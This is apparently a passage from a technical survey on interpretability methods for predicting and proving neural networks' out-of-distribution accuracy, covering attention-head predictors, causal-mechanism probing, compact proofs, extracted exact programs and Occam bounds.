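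Hierarchical heads come in two main types. A violation-detecting head always favours the brackets that are violations. A sign-matching head favours the violations if the last bracket is one, and the other brackets if it isn't. In "())(((" the last bracket is not a violation, so a sign-matching head favours the five brackets that are not violations. In "()))" the last bracket is a violation, so it favours the last two brackets, which are both violations. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. No network had a hierarchical head in its first layer, which fits the finding that one-layer networks never learned the nested rule.

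Li and colleagues looked for a similar sign in 79 six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions. The networks have the same design and differ essentially only in their random seeds. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same result on every training sentence, but they give different results on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does".

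Here the sign is a head in the first three layers that gives the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of ID sentences. This sign is less specific than the one for brackets because the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every ID sentence, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would qualify too.

### How well the heads predict the rule

Among two- and three-layer bracket networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled more than half of the OOD strings False, but only 68% of the networks that labelled most strings False had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore strong evidence that a network tends to follow the nested rule, but its absence is weak evidence against this. Other research has shown that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so it may not need a visible attention pattern.

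The sign was less informative for question formation. Of the 79 networks, 59 had the head, and 76% of those (about 45) favoured the main-clause rule on OOD sentences. The published rates imply that about 8 of the 20 networks without the head did too. Predicting the main-clause rule only when the head is present would be right for 57 networks, or 72%. Predicting it for every network, without looking inside any of them, would be right for 53, or 67%.

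Li and colleagues also tested their predictors on networks they had not used for fitting. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen network that follows the nested rule than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

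| Information used | Random selection of unseen networks | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention on ID strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On randomly selected networks, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than the internals did. Depth and weight decay strongly influence the rule, and a third of the networks have one layer, which makes them easy to classify. The last column compares only networks with the same depth and weight decay. Their settings differ only in the number of heads, so a score near 0.5 for the settings was almost inevitable. The 0.73 is more informative because it shows that the heads help to distinguish networks that depth and weight decay cannot.

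But the general statistics, such as the average position of a head's attention and its largest single weight, did slightly better than the heads. None of these statistics uses the definition of nesting, and a standard classifier turned them into a prediction without anyone having to interpret them. The successful predictions therefore show that ID attention contains information about OOD behaviour, but they give little support to the explanation in terms of violations. Li and colleagues accept that the heads are one instance of a broader signal. At least for small networks, these results contradict Lee and colleagues, whose comparison of methods rates attention patterns as not predictive.

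### Disabling the heads

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks depended on these attention patterns. They forced every head to attend equally to every position available to it and left the rest of the network unchanged. ID accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but OOD accuracy often changed a lot. Across networks, the changes in ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.24), so an ablation tested on ID strings would not have reliably shown how much the patterns mattered on OOD strings.

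The direction of the change depended on how the heads behaved on OOD strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads became less accurate after the ablation, as we would expect if those heads help to apply the nested rule, while networks with sign-matching heads became more accurate. Sign-matching heads appear to suppress the nested rule, even though they are about as strongly associated with it as violation-detecting heads. Ablating one head at a time or replacing each head's attention with its average had weaker effects in the same directions.

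Some heads, however, change type between ID and OOD strings. Every OOD string has equal numbers of both brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation and a sign-matching head should favour the other brackets. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their heads' ID behaviour, as the predictions did, the ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. The evidence that a predictive head can suppress the rule therefore comes mainly from heads classified on OOD strings. The ID sign may be closer to an ordinary cause than the main result suggests.

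They offer two possible explanations for the suppression. Sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning the nested rule, or they may malfunction on out-of-distribution strings. These heads are more common in networks trained with weight decay, so they are unlikely to be leftovers from early training.

Disabling the question-formation heads had no detectable effect, changing average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and leaving ID accuracy at 100%. Other heads may have compensated, or the networks may never have used these heads to choose the auxiliary.

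### Predicting whether individual answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, take a different approach. (The first author is not the Huang of the studies of RASP programs.) They mainly study one network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predict whether its answer to each new input is right. They use five tasks:

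- **Names:** give the name that occurs only once in a sentence, as in the example about Ana and Ben.
- **Prices:** say whether a price lies between two bounds.
- **Countries:** complete a record with the country of a given city.
- **Exam questions:** answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects.
- **Harry Potter:** obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books when asked where a passage comes from.

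Earlier research had identified a mechanism for each task, although only a partial one for the last three. Huang and colleagues tested two shifts per task, which they chose because they noticeably lowered accuracy. Each shift changes the inputs but not the task, for example by adding typing errors or using another currency symbol. The researchers define a shift relative to the task because Llama's training data are not available for comparison.

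The mechanism for the price task checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues use distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the result of each check. They run the search on ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly, which they call the verified inputs.

Suppose the new input asks whether an item costing £7 costs between £5 and £10, and the model answers yes. Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether this answer came from the known mechanism:

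1. Choose a verified input that fails only the lower-bound check, such as an item costing $6 with bounds of $8 and $12. The model answers no.
2. Run the model on this input again, but replace the stored result of the lower-bound check with the one from the £7 run.
3. See whether the answer changes to yes. It should if the £7 run stored "true" for this check, because both checks are then true.
4. Repeat with other verified inputs, and test the upper-bound check in the same way.

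The score is the share of these runs that give the expected answer. A high score predicts that the model's answer to the £7 question is right. This assumes that an answer is more reliable when it comes from a mechanism that worked on the verified inputs.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute than counterfactual simulation because it doesn't require an extra run of the model for each verified input. It uses verified inputs to train a linear classifier to label the stored value of each check "true" or "false". If the classifier gives "true" a probability of 99% on the £7 run, the method predicts a right answer. If the probability is only 55%, the stored value lies near the boundary between true and false, and the answer is doubtful. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

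### Results on shifted inputs

AUC-ROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Huang and colleagues compared their methods with confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The table shows six of the ten shifts, with the best of four versions of the confidence score and the better of two versions of counterfactual simulation.

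| Task and shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names in place of American ones | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices: another currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Countries: record in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions: a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
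| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Another experiment on the country task progressively increased the shift. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. The model was right 89% of the time when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. From Vietnam to Suriname, the AUC-ROC of the best version of the confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's hardly changed (0.932 and 0.931).

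The gains depend on knowing a lot about the task. With the new currency symbol, the better version of counterfactual simulation extracts the yes or no from the model's output. A simpler version that uses the output's token probabilities without picking out the yes or no scored 0.624, no better than the confidence score. Value probing was inconsistent, scoring 0.777 on that shift but only 0.603 on the ordinary country task.

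Results were also weaker on the exam questions. Without any shift, confidence scores reached 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for choosing among the listed options. If the model works out the wrong answer to an algebra problem and then correctly selects the matching option, that mechanism has worked properly, so checking it cannot reveal the mistake.

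AUC-ROC measures only ranking, so even with a perfect score, we would not know how many answers are wrong or what threshold separates them from the right ones. The method also has to run the model on each new input, so it could flag doubtful answers during use but cannot support a claim about inputs that nobody has run. For names and prices, a few lines of ordinary code could check the answers directly, so those tasks mainly show that the method can work.

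### Must a predictive sign also be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. For their best evidence, they trained the same kind of probe at different places in the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the names task, a probe at the last token of the prompt scored 0.822 before any distribution shift, 0.607 with Chinese names and 0.444 with a reworded prompt, which is worse than guessing. A probe at the place that stores the causal variable scored 0.914, 0.806 and 0.665 in the same three conditions.

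On two of the five tasks, the last token also holds the causal variable, so those tasks cannot separate the two explanations. The other three tasks cover six shifts, and the probe on the causal variable beat both non-causal probes on five of them. The exception was the reworded names task, where a probe on activations outside the proposed mechanism scored 0.749. These results support the conclusion as a tendency, but not the claim that only causal features work.

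Li and colleagues argue instead that a feature of a network's internals can help predict its behaviour without causing it. They compare their approach to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to a person's response to painkillers. Their clearest example is the question-formation heads, which helped to predict the rule on unseen networks even though disabling them made no measurable difference.

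The two studies can both be right, because one compares networks and the other compares inputs to the same network. If training that produces the nested rule also tends to produce a certain kind of head, that head can help to identify the networks that learned the rule, even if it does nothing useful. Within a single network, an internal feature that doesn't affect the answer can predict errors only if it correlates with something that does, and a shift in the inputs may break that correlation. Across networks, a change in the training procedure may also break the correlation between the head and the rule. Researchers can therefore trust a non-causal sign most when they have checked it on other networks trained the same way.

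Even a representation that strongly affects the output may be a poor predictor of whether the output is right, as Huang and colleagues found for some representations in early layers. They suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. In the price example, the model might correctly represent the number 7 in an early layer, then compare it wrongly with 10.

Li and colleagues' approach needs many trained networks whose OOD behaviour is known, which would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier language model. They add that random variation between runs matters less in larger models, so there may also be less for the internals to predict. Huang and colleagues' approach needs only one network, but the network's mechanism for the task must already be known, which is true of few of the tasks people give language models.

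### A competition on olympiad problems

Štefánik and colleagues' AIMO Interpretability Challenge tests prediction on harder tasks, for which nobody has fully described the mechanism a model uses. (AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, a separate competition for models that solve olympiad problems.) Each entry is a program that receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as rephrasing the problem or adding irrelevant information. The program must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change.

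The organisers obtain the correct labels by running the model on many altered versions of the problem. They label the model not robust if it gets most versions wrong, and robust otherwise. A model that fails on 40% of the versions could therefore count as robust, although the organisers plan to leave out unclear cases. Even a perfect entry would not identify the models that solve every version of a problem.

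With 150 training problems, 30 hidden test problems and at least eight models, the organisers expect about 1,200 labelled cases for training and 240 for testing. If the test cases were independent, an entry with 70% accuracy would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The actual margin is probably larger, because several cases share each problem.

The organisers have tried two simple methods on a sample of the data, using an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

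| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the last token of the problem | 58.37% (± 7.5) |
| Classifier using signs of uncertainty while the model reasons | 69.23% (± 10.13) |

These are the best results from several types of classifier, and their ranges are wide, so the probe's advantage over guessing is uncertain. The higher score came from the model's uncertainty. Confidence scores were also competitive on Huang and colleagues' exam questions, where the known mechanism was incomplete.

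The rules let entrants use a model's weights and activations, but also its token probabilities and other statistics that require no understanding of its internals. To show that interpretability helped, an entry that uses the internals would therefore have to beat the best entry that does not.

The final results are not yet available. Štefánik and colleagues list 25 October 2026 as the submission deadline on the competition's website. They plan to check and analyse the results in the first half of November and hold a workshop on 11 December.

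## Proving accuracy on a stated set of inputs

Tests and searches leave most inputs unexamined, so the network could always behave differently on an untried input. A mathematical proof rules this out for every input in the set covered by the theorem, regardless of where the training data came from. For example, a proof that a bracket network follows the nested rule on every string of up to 40 symbols would apply to "())(" as well as to the training strings.

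When the set is finite, a computer can in principle always prove the network's accuracy by running it on every input. Larger sets take too much computation to check this way, so researchers need an argument that covers many inputs at once. Such arguments usually prove only a lower bound that is below the true accuracy. For a network that is right on 99.9% of inputs, researchers might only manage to prove that it is right on at least 70%. A bound is tight if it is close to the true accuracy, and vacuous if it is true but useless, such as "at least 0%".

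### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used knowledge of a network's mechanism to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no neuron layers. There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists, and each network trained on 384,000 random ones, at most about 2.3% of the total.

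The network gives its answer at the last position. The attention head brings information there from all four numbers, and a direct path that bypasses the head also carries information about the last number.

The head gives larger numbers more attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of its position or the last number in the list. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, raising each number's logit in proportion to the attention it receives. In the list 50, 20, 35, 8, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the network outputs 50.

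Lists with close numbers are harder. In 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest. A number that received all the attention would have a logit about 21.7 above the others on average, so here 50 leads 49 by only about 1.5. The direct path's contributions are typically around 2.5 in size, which could overturn that lead. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists contain only such numbers.

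### Cutting the number of cases

Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a record of that calculation on the trained weights. The simplest calculation runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

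A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 lists whose largest number is 50, whose last number is 20, and whose other two numbers are both below 50, because the 50 can be in any of the first three positions and each of the other two numbers has 50 possible values.

Suppose the two smaller numbers are 31 and 8. Gross and colleagues prove that the head's push towards any given wrong answer lies between its push with two 31s and its push with two 8s, as long as the order of the list is handled properly. So if the network is right in both of those cases, it is also right with 31 and 8. The proof therefore needs to check only the 50 cases in which the two smaller numbers are equal, assuming the least favourable order each time.

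If all 50 cases pass, the proof certifies all 7,500 lists. If 45 pass, it certifies the 3 × 45² = 6,075 lists whose smaller numbers both come from those 45, and counts the other 1,425 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right. Over all the groups, the proof checks 178,816 cases instead of 16.8 million lists. Most of the remaining saving comes from computing shared intermediate results once and reusing them.

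| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy (mean of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check cases with equal smaller numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Treat many smaller numbers as one case | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Some of that loss comes from a shortcut in the calculation, which adds the direct path's strongest push towards any wrong answer to the head's strongest push towards any wrong answer, even if one push is towards 49 and the other towards 12. The sum can overstate the push towards any single wrong answer, which can make the proven accuracy too low but doesn't invalidate the proof.

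### Why shorter proofs prove less

The third proof treats all numbers far enough below the largest as one case, using the worst attention and the worst copying found anywhere among them. It can do this because attention rises steadily with size. It counts a list as wrong if any smaller number is too close to the largest, which greatly lowers the accuracy it can prove. If every smaller number had to be at least 5 below the largest, for example, the proof could certify at most 77% of the lists, even if every check passed.

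A bound also weakens when the proof takes the worst case separately for parts of the network that depend on the same number. Suppose two parts contribute 5 and −4 to the right answer's lead when the last number is 20, and −4 and 5 when it is 30. The total is 1 either way, but adding each part's worst value gives −8, which no list can produce. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the predictable share of one part (here, its average for each last number) into the other before looking for the worst case. This restores the total of 1 in the example, and in their proofs it raised the accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

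The unexplained part of the network causes a deeper problem for a proof. According to Gross and colleagues' explanation, a number's position hardly affects the attention it receives, and an ordinary ablation supports this. When they set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%, practically unchanged. But the real network still contains that part, so a proof has to assume it takes whichever of its possible values does the most harm. They call this a pessimal ablation.

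This assumption can be far more pessimistic than the network's behaviour warrants. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small contributions to the right answer's lead, each equal to 1 or −1. If their signs are unrelated, their total is usually within about 200 of zero, so a lead of 500 is quite safe. But a proof that uses only the size of each contribution must allow for all 10,000 being negative, which would give a total of −10,000, twenty times the size of the lead.

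Something similar happens with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices together. One pattern, which ranks numbers by size, is about 620 times as strong in the product as the next strongest, so replacing the product with this pattern alone causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the leftovers from the separate matrices combining in the worst possible way. This makes the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

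In one variant of the proof, which simplifies the direct path and uses a crude bound on what the simplification leaves out, the proven accuracy collapses to 0.0003%. That is about 57 lists, fewer than the 64 that repeat one number four times. A better bound on the omitted part raises the proven accuracy to 63.3%.

A more faithful explanation does help. Across the 151 networks, the same kind of proof tended to give tighter bounds when ranking by size dominated the attention scores more strongly. Gross and colleagues also propose measuring understanding by proof length. But they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a real network. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem.

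### What the bound adds to random testing

The advantage over exhaustive checking grows with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. There are about 10^36 possible lists of that length, and checking them all would take 2^148 operations. The method that gave 95.31% for four numbers proved an average accuracy of 88.4% for 20, in under two minutes.

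Random testing would still measure average accuracy better. A few thousand random lists are enough to estimate it to within a fraction of a percentage point with 95% confidence, whereas the proof guarantees only that it is at least 88%. Although the proof is certain, few users would prefer that guarantee to a nearly certain estimate of 99%.

The proof is more useful than a random test when the inputs shift, because a random test doesn't identify which inputs are safe. The proof divides the possible lists into groups and gives a bound for each, so researchers can recalculate the overall bound for any other distribution over the same lists. In the example where 6,075 of a group's 7,500 lists are certified, a user who drew evenly from the whole group would have a guaranteed accuracy of 81%, but one who sent only the other 1,425 lists would have no guarantee.

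Gross and colleagues' general argument also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. A complete proof would have to show that rounding never changes the conclusion. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to be able to do this, but left it to future work.

### Networks with more layers

Modular addition is a group operation, as are combining rotations and rearranging objects. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, and that a more detailed explanation of the mechanism gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. This supports the idea that pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves out, rather than proof itself, weaken the bounds, since a more detailed explanation leaves out less.

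These proofs took a lot of work because experts had to design one for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to construct them automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers of the first network with one shared set of features. If the features explained the activations perfectly, researchers could follow the features through the network instead of following every input in full.

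Because the description is imperfect, the proof has to track its error from layer to layer. Let ε₍l₎ be the largest possible error after layer l, K₍l₎ the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ₍l₎ the new error that arises in the layer. Then

ε₍l₎ ≤ K₍l₎ ε₍l−1₎ + δ₍l₎.

Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives. The bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, and 10.23 after ten. This bound assumes the worst case, in which every layer doubles the error. The actual error might stay near 0.01 through all ten layers, because a layer that can double some errors may shrink most others.

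New errors arise partly because features interact. A neuron's output depends on the sum of the features that reach it, so adding up each feature's separate effect gives the wrong result. The proposed proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, the strongest feature accounted on average for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate its features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in how well it described the activations.

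Even so, the method gives useful bounds only within single neuron layers, and the bound for the whole model is vacuous. The proposed theorem also concerns the model's loss on a given dataset, so even with a tight bound, a claim about inputs outside that dataset would need further argument.

### Circuits certified over a region

Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit's outputs stay within δ of the network's in small regions around chosen images. These certificates can support an accuracy claim if researchers also prove that the circuit gives the correct class a large enough lead throughout each region. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the circuit scores the correct class at least 0.5 above every other class. The network's score for the correct class could be 0.1 lower than the circuit's, and its score for another class 0.1 higher, so the correct class still leads by at least 0.3 and the network is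 right throughout the region. As with the Fourier formula for modular addition, the error has to be less than half the lead.

The circuit certificate is a roundabout way to prove accuracy alone, because verification software can check the network directly for any input in the region that leads to a forbidden output, such as the wrong class. The certificate is useful when the explanation itself matters, for example when someone wants to use the circuit to predict the effect of an intervention.

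Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the components outside them. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the other components at zero or at their average values, but the result may depend on that choice. The second certificate guarantees that the circuit still matches the network on the chosen images when the other components take any values that inputs from the region could produce. This resembles Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation, but covers only the chosen images and regions.

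The software can solve such problems exactly for networks made of simple linear pieces, but it usually saves time by solving a looser version, so a failed check does not show that the circuit and network ever disagree. Finding a small circuit is also slow, because the search runs a new check each time it considers removing a component. Hadad and colleagues' experiments used standard image networks from verification research, not large language models.

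### Programs proved exact

A proof can cover inputs of every length if the network's behaviour reduces to a finite set of rules. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to carry out arithmetic on a grid that can grow without limit. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to another cell. The training data recorded an expert program's reads, writes and moves, but not the internal state that determined them.

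| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The networks succeeded up to the lengths in the last column, which were the longest tested. These results are impressive, but they come from a finite set of tests. Papazov and colleagues note that an earlier network, the Neural GPU, could add random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in training, but was later found to fail on long carries and on some highly regular inputs. They therefore tested their own networks on numbers made of a single repeated digit as well as on random ones.

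Papazov and colleagues then converted the trained networks into finite machines. In one version of the design, the network's weights represent the probabilities of moving from one internal state to another and of taking each action. Always choosing the most probable option produces a machine with a fixed table of rules. They prove that the extracted machines behave exactly like the expert programs for binary and decimal addition and multiplication.

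Such a proof can be finite even though there are infinitely many numbers to add. It lists every pair of states that the extracted machine and the expert program can reach at the same time when started together. If the two take the same action for every symbol in every pair, they can never diverge, however long the input is. The D-RASP programs extracted from transformers needed to match their networks on only 90% of random inputs, whereas a single wrong entry among the reachable cases would make this proof fail.

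They also trained a network with 4,335 parameters to run other programs, which it reads from the grid. After training on 75 traces of five programs, it correctly ran five new ones in tests with up to 500 symbols. The machine extracted from it is provably equivalent to the expert, which can run any program, so the theorem covers programs that were not in the training data.

All these theorems are about the extracted machines. The trained network stores its state as a list of continuous numbers, and small deviations that the extraction rounds away could build up as the network runs. Suppose each step left 99.99% of the probability on the correct state and the rest never returned. After 10,000 steps, only about 37% would remain there, and the network might begin to choose wrong actions. To extend the proofs to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need assumptions about the networks'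 stability, which they support with experiments but do not prove. The claim that a trained network correctly adds numbers of any length still depends on those assumptions.

Proofs are much easier for networks whose weights are written rather than learned. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks directly from descriptions of their tasks. They certified 12 of the networks as exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single constant. The largest fixed-size card-number check covers all 10^16 possible 16-digit numbers.

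Most of these weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so the computer's arithmetic involves no rounding as long as the sums stay small enough. Trained weights do not usually have this form. The structure of these networks is also known from their design, so a proof does not have to bound the effect of any unexplained part. These proofs therefore give little reason to expect similar ones for trained networks. They do show why the stated set of inputs matters. The network that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 but outputs 4,096 for anything longer, with no sign that the answer is wrong.

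### Estimates in place of worst cases

If worst-case assumptions make the bounds vacuous, researchers could try to estimate what the remainder typically does. Gross and colleagues suggest this as a way past compounding errors, and cite work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on the presumption of independence. Such arguments, called heuristic arguments, treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and new information can overturn the resulting estimate.

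A proof that uses only the sizes of the 10,000 small contributions cannot rule out a total of −10,000. A heuristic argument presumes that their signs are independent, so the total is roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 100. The chance that it overturns a lead of 500 is then about one in 3.5 million. That estimate would be useful because random testing would need about ten million runs without an error to support a similar claim.

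This heuristic argument guarantees nothing, because the contributions may not be independent. Suppose they come in 100 blocks of 100, and all those in a block have the same sign. Each contribution still looks random on its own, but the standard deviation of the total is 1,000, and the chance of overturning the lead is about 31%. The heuristic estimate would be wrong by a factor of about a million until someone discovered the blocks and revised it. Such dependence is quite plausible in a neural network, because training adjusts all its parts together.

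Defenders of heuristic arguments can reply that a worst-case proof with a vacuous bound is no help either, and that critics can at least challenge the stated assumptions behind an estimate. Random tests can also expose a large error in the estimate, since a failure rate of 31% would show up almost immediately. They would help much less if the true rate were one in a million instead of one in 3.5 million, and heuristic arguments have the most to offer when failures are very rare. A heuristic argument could reasonably support a claim about a failure rate that includes the independence assumptions, but not a claim that the network is right on every input.

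## What the simplicity of a mechanism adds to confidence

When no proof is available, people often argue that a mechanism that is short and fits thousands of examples is probably the right one and will keep working on new inputs. A theorem supports this argument for new inputs from the training distribution, but extending it to other inputs requires assumptions that simplicity cannot justify.

### Four things that can be simple

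People use the word "simple" for four different things, which are easy to confuse. In the case of modular addition with p = 113, they are:

- The target rule. In a programming language, "(a+b)%113" takes nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits each.
- The function that the network computes, meaning its complete list of outputs. If the network is right on all 12,769 pairs, this function is the target rule and is just as simple. If it is wrong on 50 scattered pairs, an exact description has to list those too.
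- The network's weights, which may be few, small or easy to compress. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.
- The human explanation. It may be short because the function is simple, or because it leaves things out. The five-frequency formula fits on one line but misses 5% of the variance in the logits.

Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a code fixed in advance. The theorem concerns the function that the network computes, weight decay acts on the network's weights, and researchers often have only an explanation of the network. To use a short explanation as support for a claim about the network, they have to show that it describes the function the network computes.

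### Why a short rule rarely fits by luck

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 3,830 pairs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so storing one takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, and storing all 3,830 takes about 26,000 bits.

Networks of this kind are large enough to memorise such lists. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) produced networks that only memorise by training one-layer transformers on the same task with completely random answers. A much smaller network, with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, could hold only 16,000 bits, which is too few to store an arbitrary list of 3,830 answers. If it got them all right, it would almost certainly be using some regularity in the data.

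The same reasoning applies to a short rule inside a large network. There are about 2^26,121 possible lists of training answers, but 200-bit descriptions can specify at most 2^200 rules. If the answers had been random, the chance that any of these rules fit them all would be at most 1 in 2^25,900. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation when a 200-bit rule does fit.

This rules out coincidence but not a shortcut, because a shortcut also reflects a real regularity in the training data.

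### The Occam bound

The counting argument also gives a limit on the error rate. Take a rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of the training distribution. The chance that it gets n independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Since at most 2^L rules have descriptions of L bits or fewer, the chance that any rule this short and this bad fits every example is at most 2^L e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of at most L bits that fits all the examples satisfies

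error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The table applies the bound with n = 3,830 and δ = 0.05. The 200-bit figure is an assumption that leaves some room beyond the nine characters of code.

| What fits the examples | L (bits) | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fixed before seeing the examples | 0 | 0.08% |
| The addition rule | 200 | 3.7% |
| The addition rule with 100 exceptions, listed one by one | 2,250 | 41% |
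| A stored list of answers | 26,000 | 471% (vacuous) |

Each exception takes about 20 bits to describe, roughly 14 to identify the pair and 7 to give its answer. More training data cannot help the stored list, because each extra example adds ln 113 (about 4.7) to the numerator of the fraction and only 1 to the denominator.

The first row is the ordinary held-out test, in which the network is fixed before the tester draws any examples. Its limit is 47 times lower than the one for the 200-bit rule, so simplicity adds very little to an in-distribution (ID) claim when fresh test data are available. Simplicity helps more when researchers have no unused data left, or have used their test set so often to choose between networks that a high score is no longer strong evidence.

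The bound requires a code fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a researcher could invent a code in which a single bit stands for whatever the network has learned, and L would always be 1. Codes chosen honestly can also give different results. If another language needed 1,000 more bits to express the addition rule, the limit would rise from 3.7% to 22%.

The bound is also useful only if the function has a short description, and a network's weights are rarely short enough. At 16 bits each, 100,000 weights take 1.6 million bits, which makes the bound useless with 3,830 examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes more generally that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly. A program extracted from the network might be short enough, but the criterion for D-RASP programs allows it to disagree with the network on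 up to 10% of inputs. With that much disagreement, a 3.7% limit on the program's error becomes a 13.7% limit on the network's.

### Beyond the training distribution

The Occam bound works because bad rules tend to make mistakes on the training examples, but a rule that is wrong only on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs makes no mistakes on those examples.

Suppose the target in the bracket task is the nested rule. The equal-count rule is a shortcut that covers only one part of the nested rule, so it has the shorter description in most languages. If each rule takes at most 200 bits to describe and the million training strings are independent draws, the bound limits the ID error of either rule to less than 0.015%, but the equal-count rule is still wrong on every string in the OOD test.

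To extend the argument to out-of-distribution inputs, we must also assume that the network processes them the same way as the training inputs, and that the right answers still follow the rule that fitted the training data.

A mechanism's simplicity gives some support to the premise that the network processes OOD inputs in the same way as familiar ones. A mechanism that switches rules on unfamiliar inputs needs a way to detect them and a second rule to apply, so it takes longer to describe, and fitting the training data doesn't require the extra parts. But a network can treat new inputs differently without any such parts. In the majority-vote example, training left the weights for later positions undetermined. The network would need more training to treat those positions like the others, even though a program would need no extra code to do so. Repeating the interventions on OOD inputs is therefore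 safer than inferring the result from simplicity.

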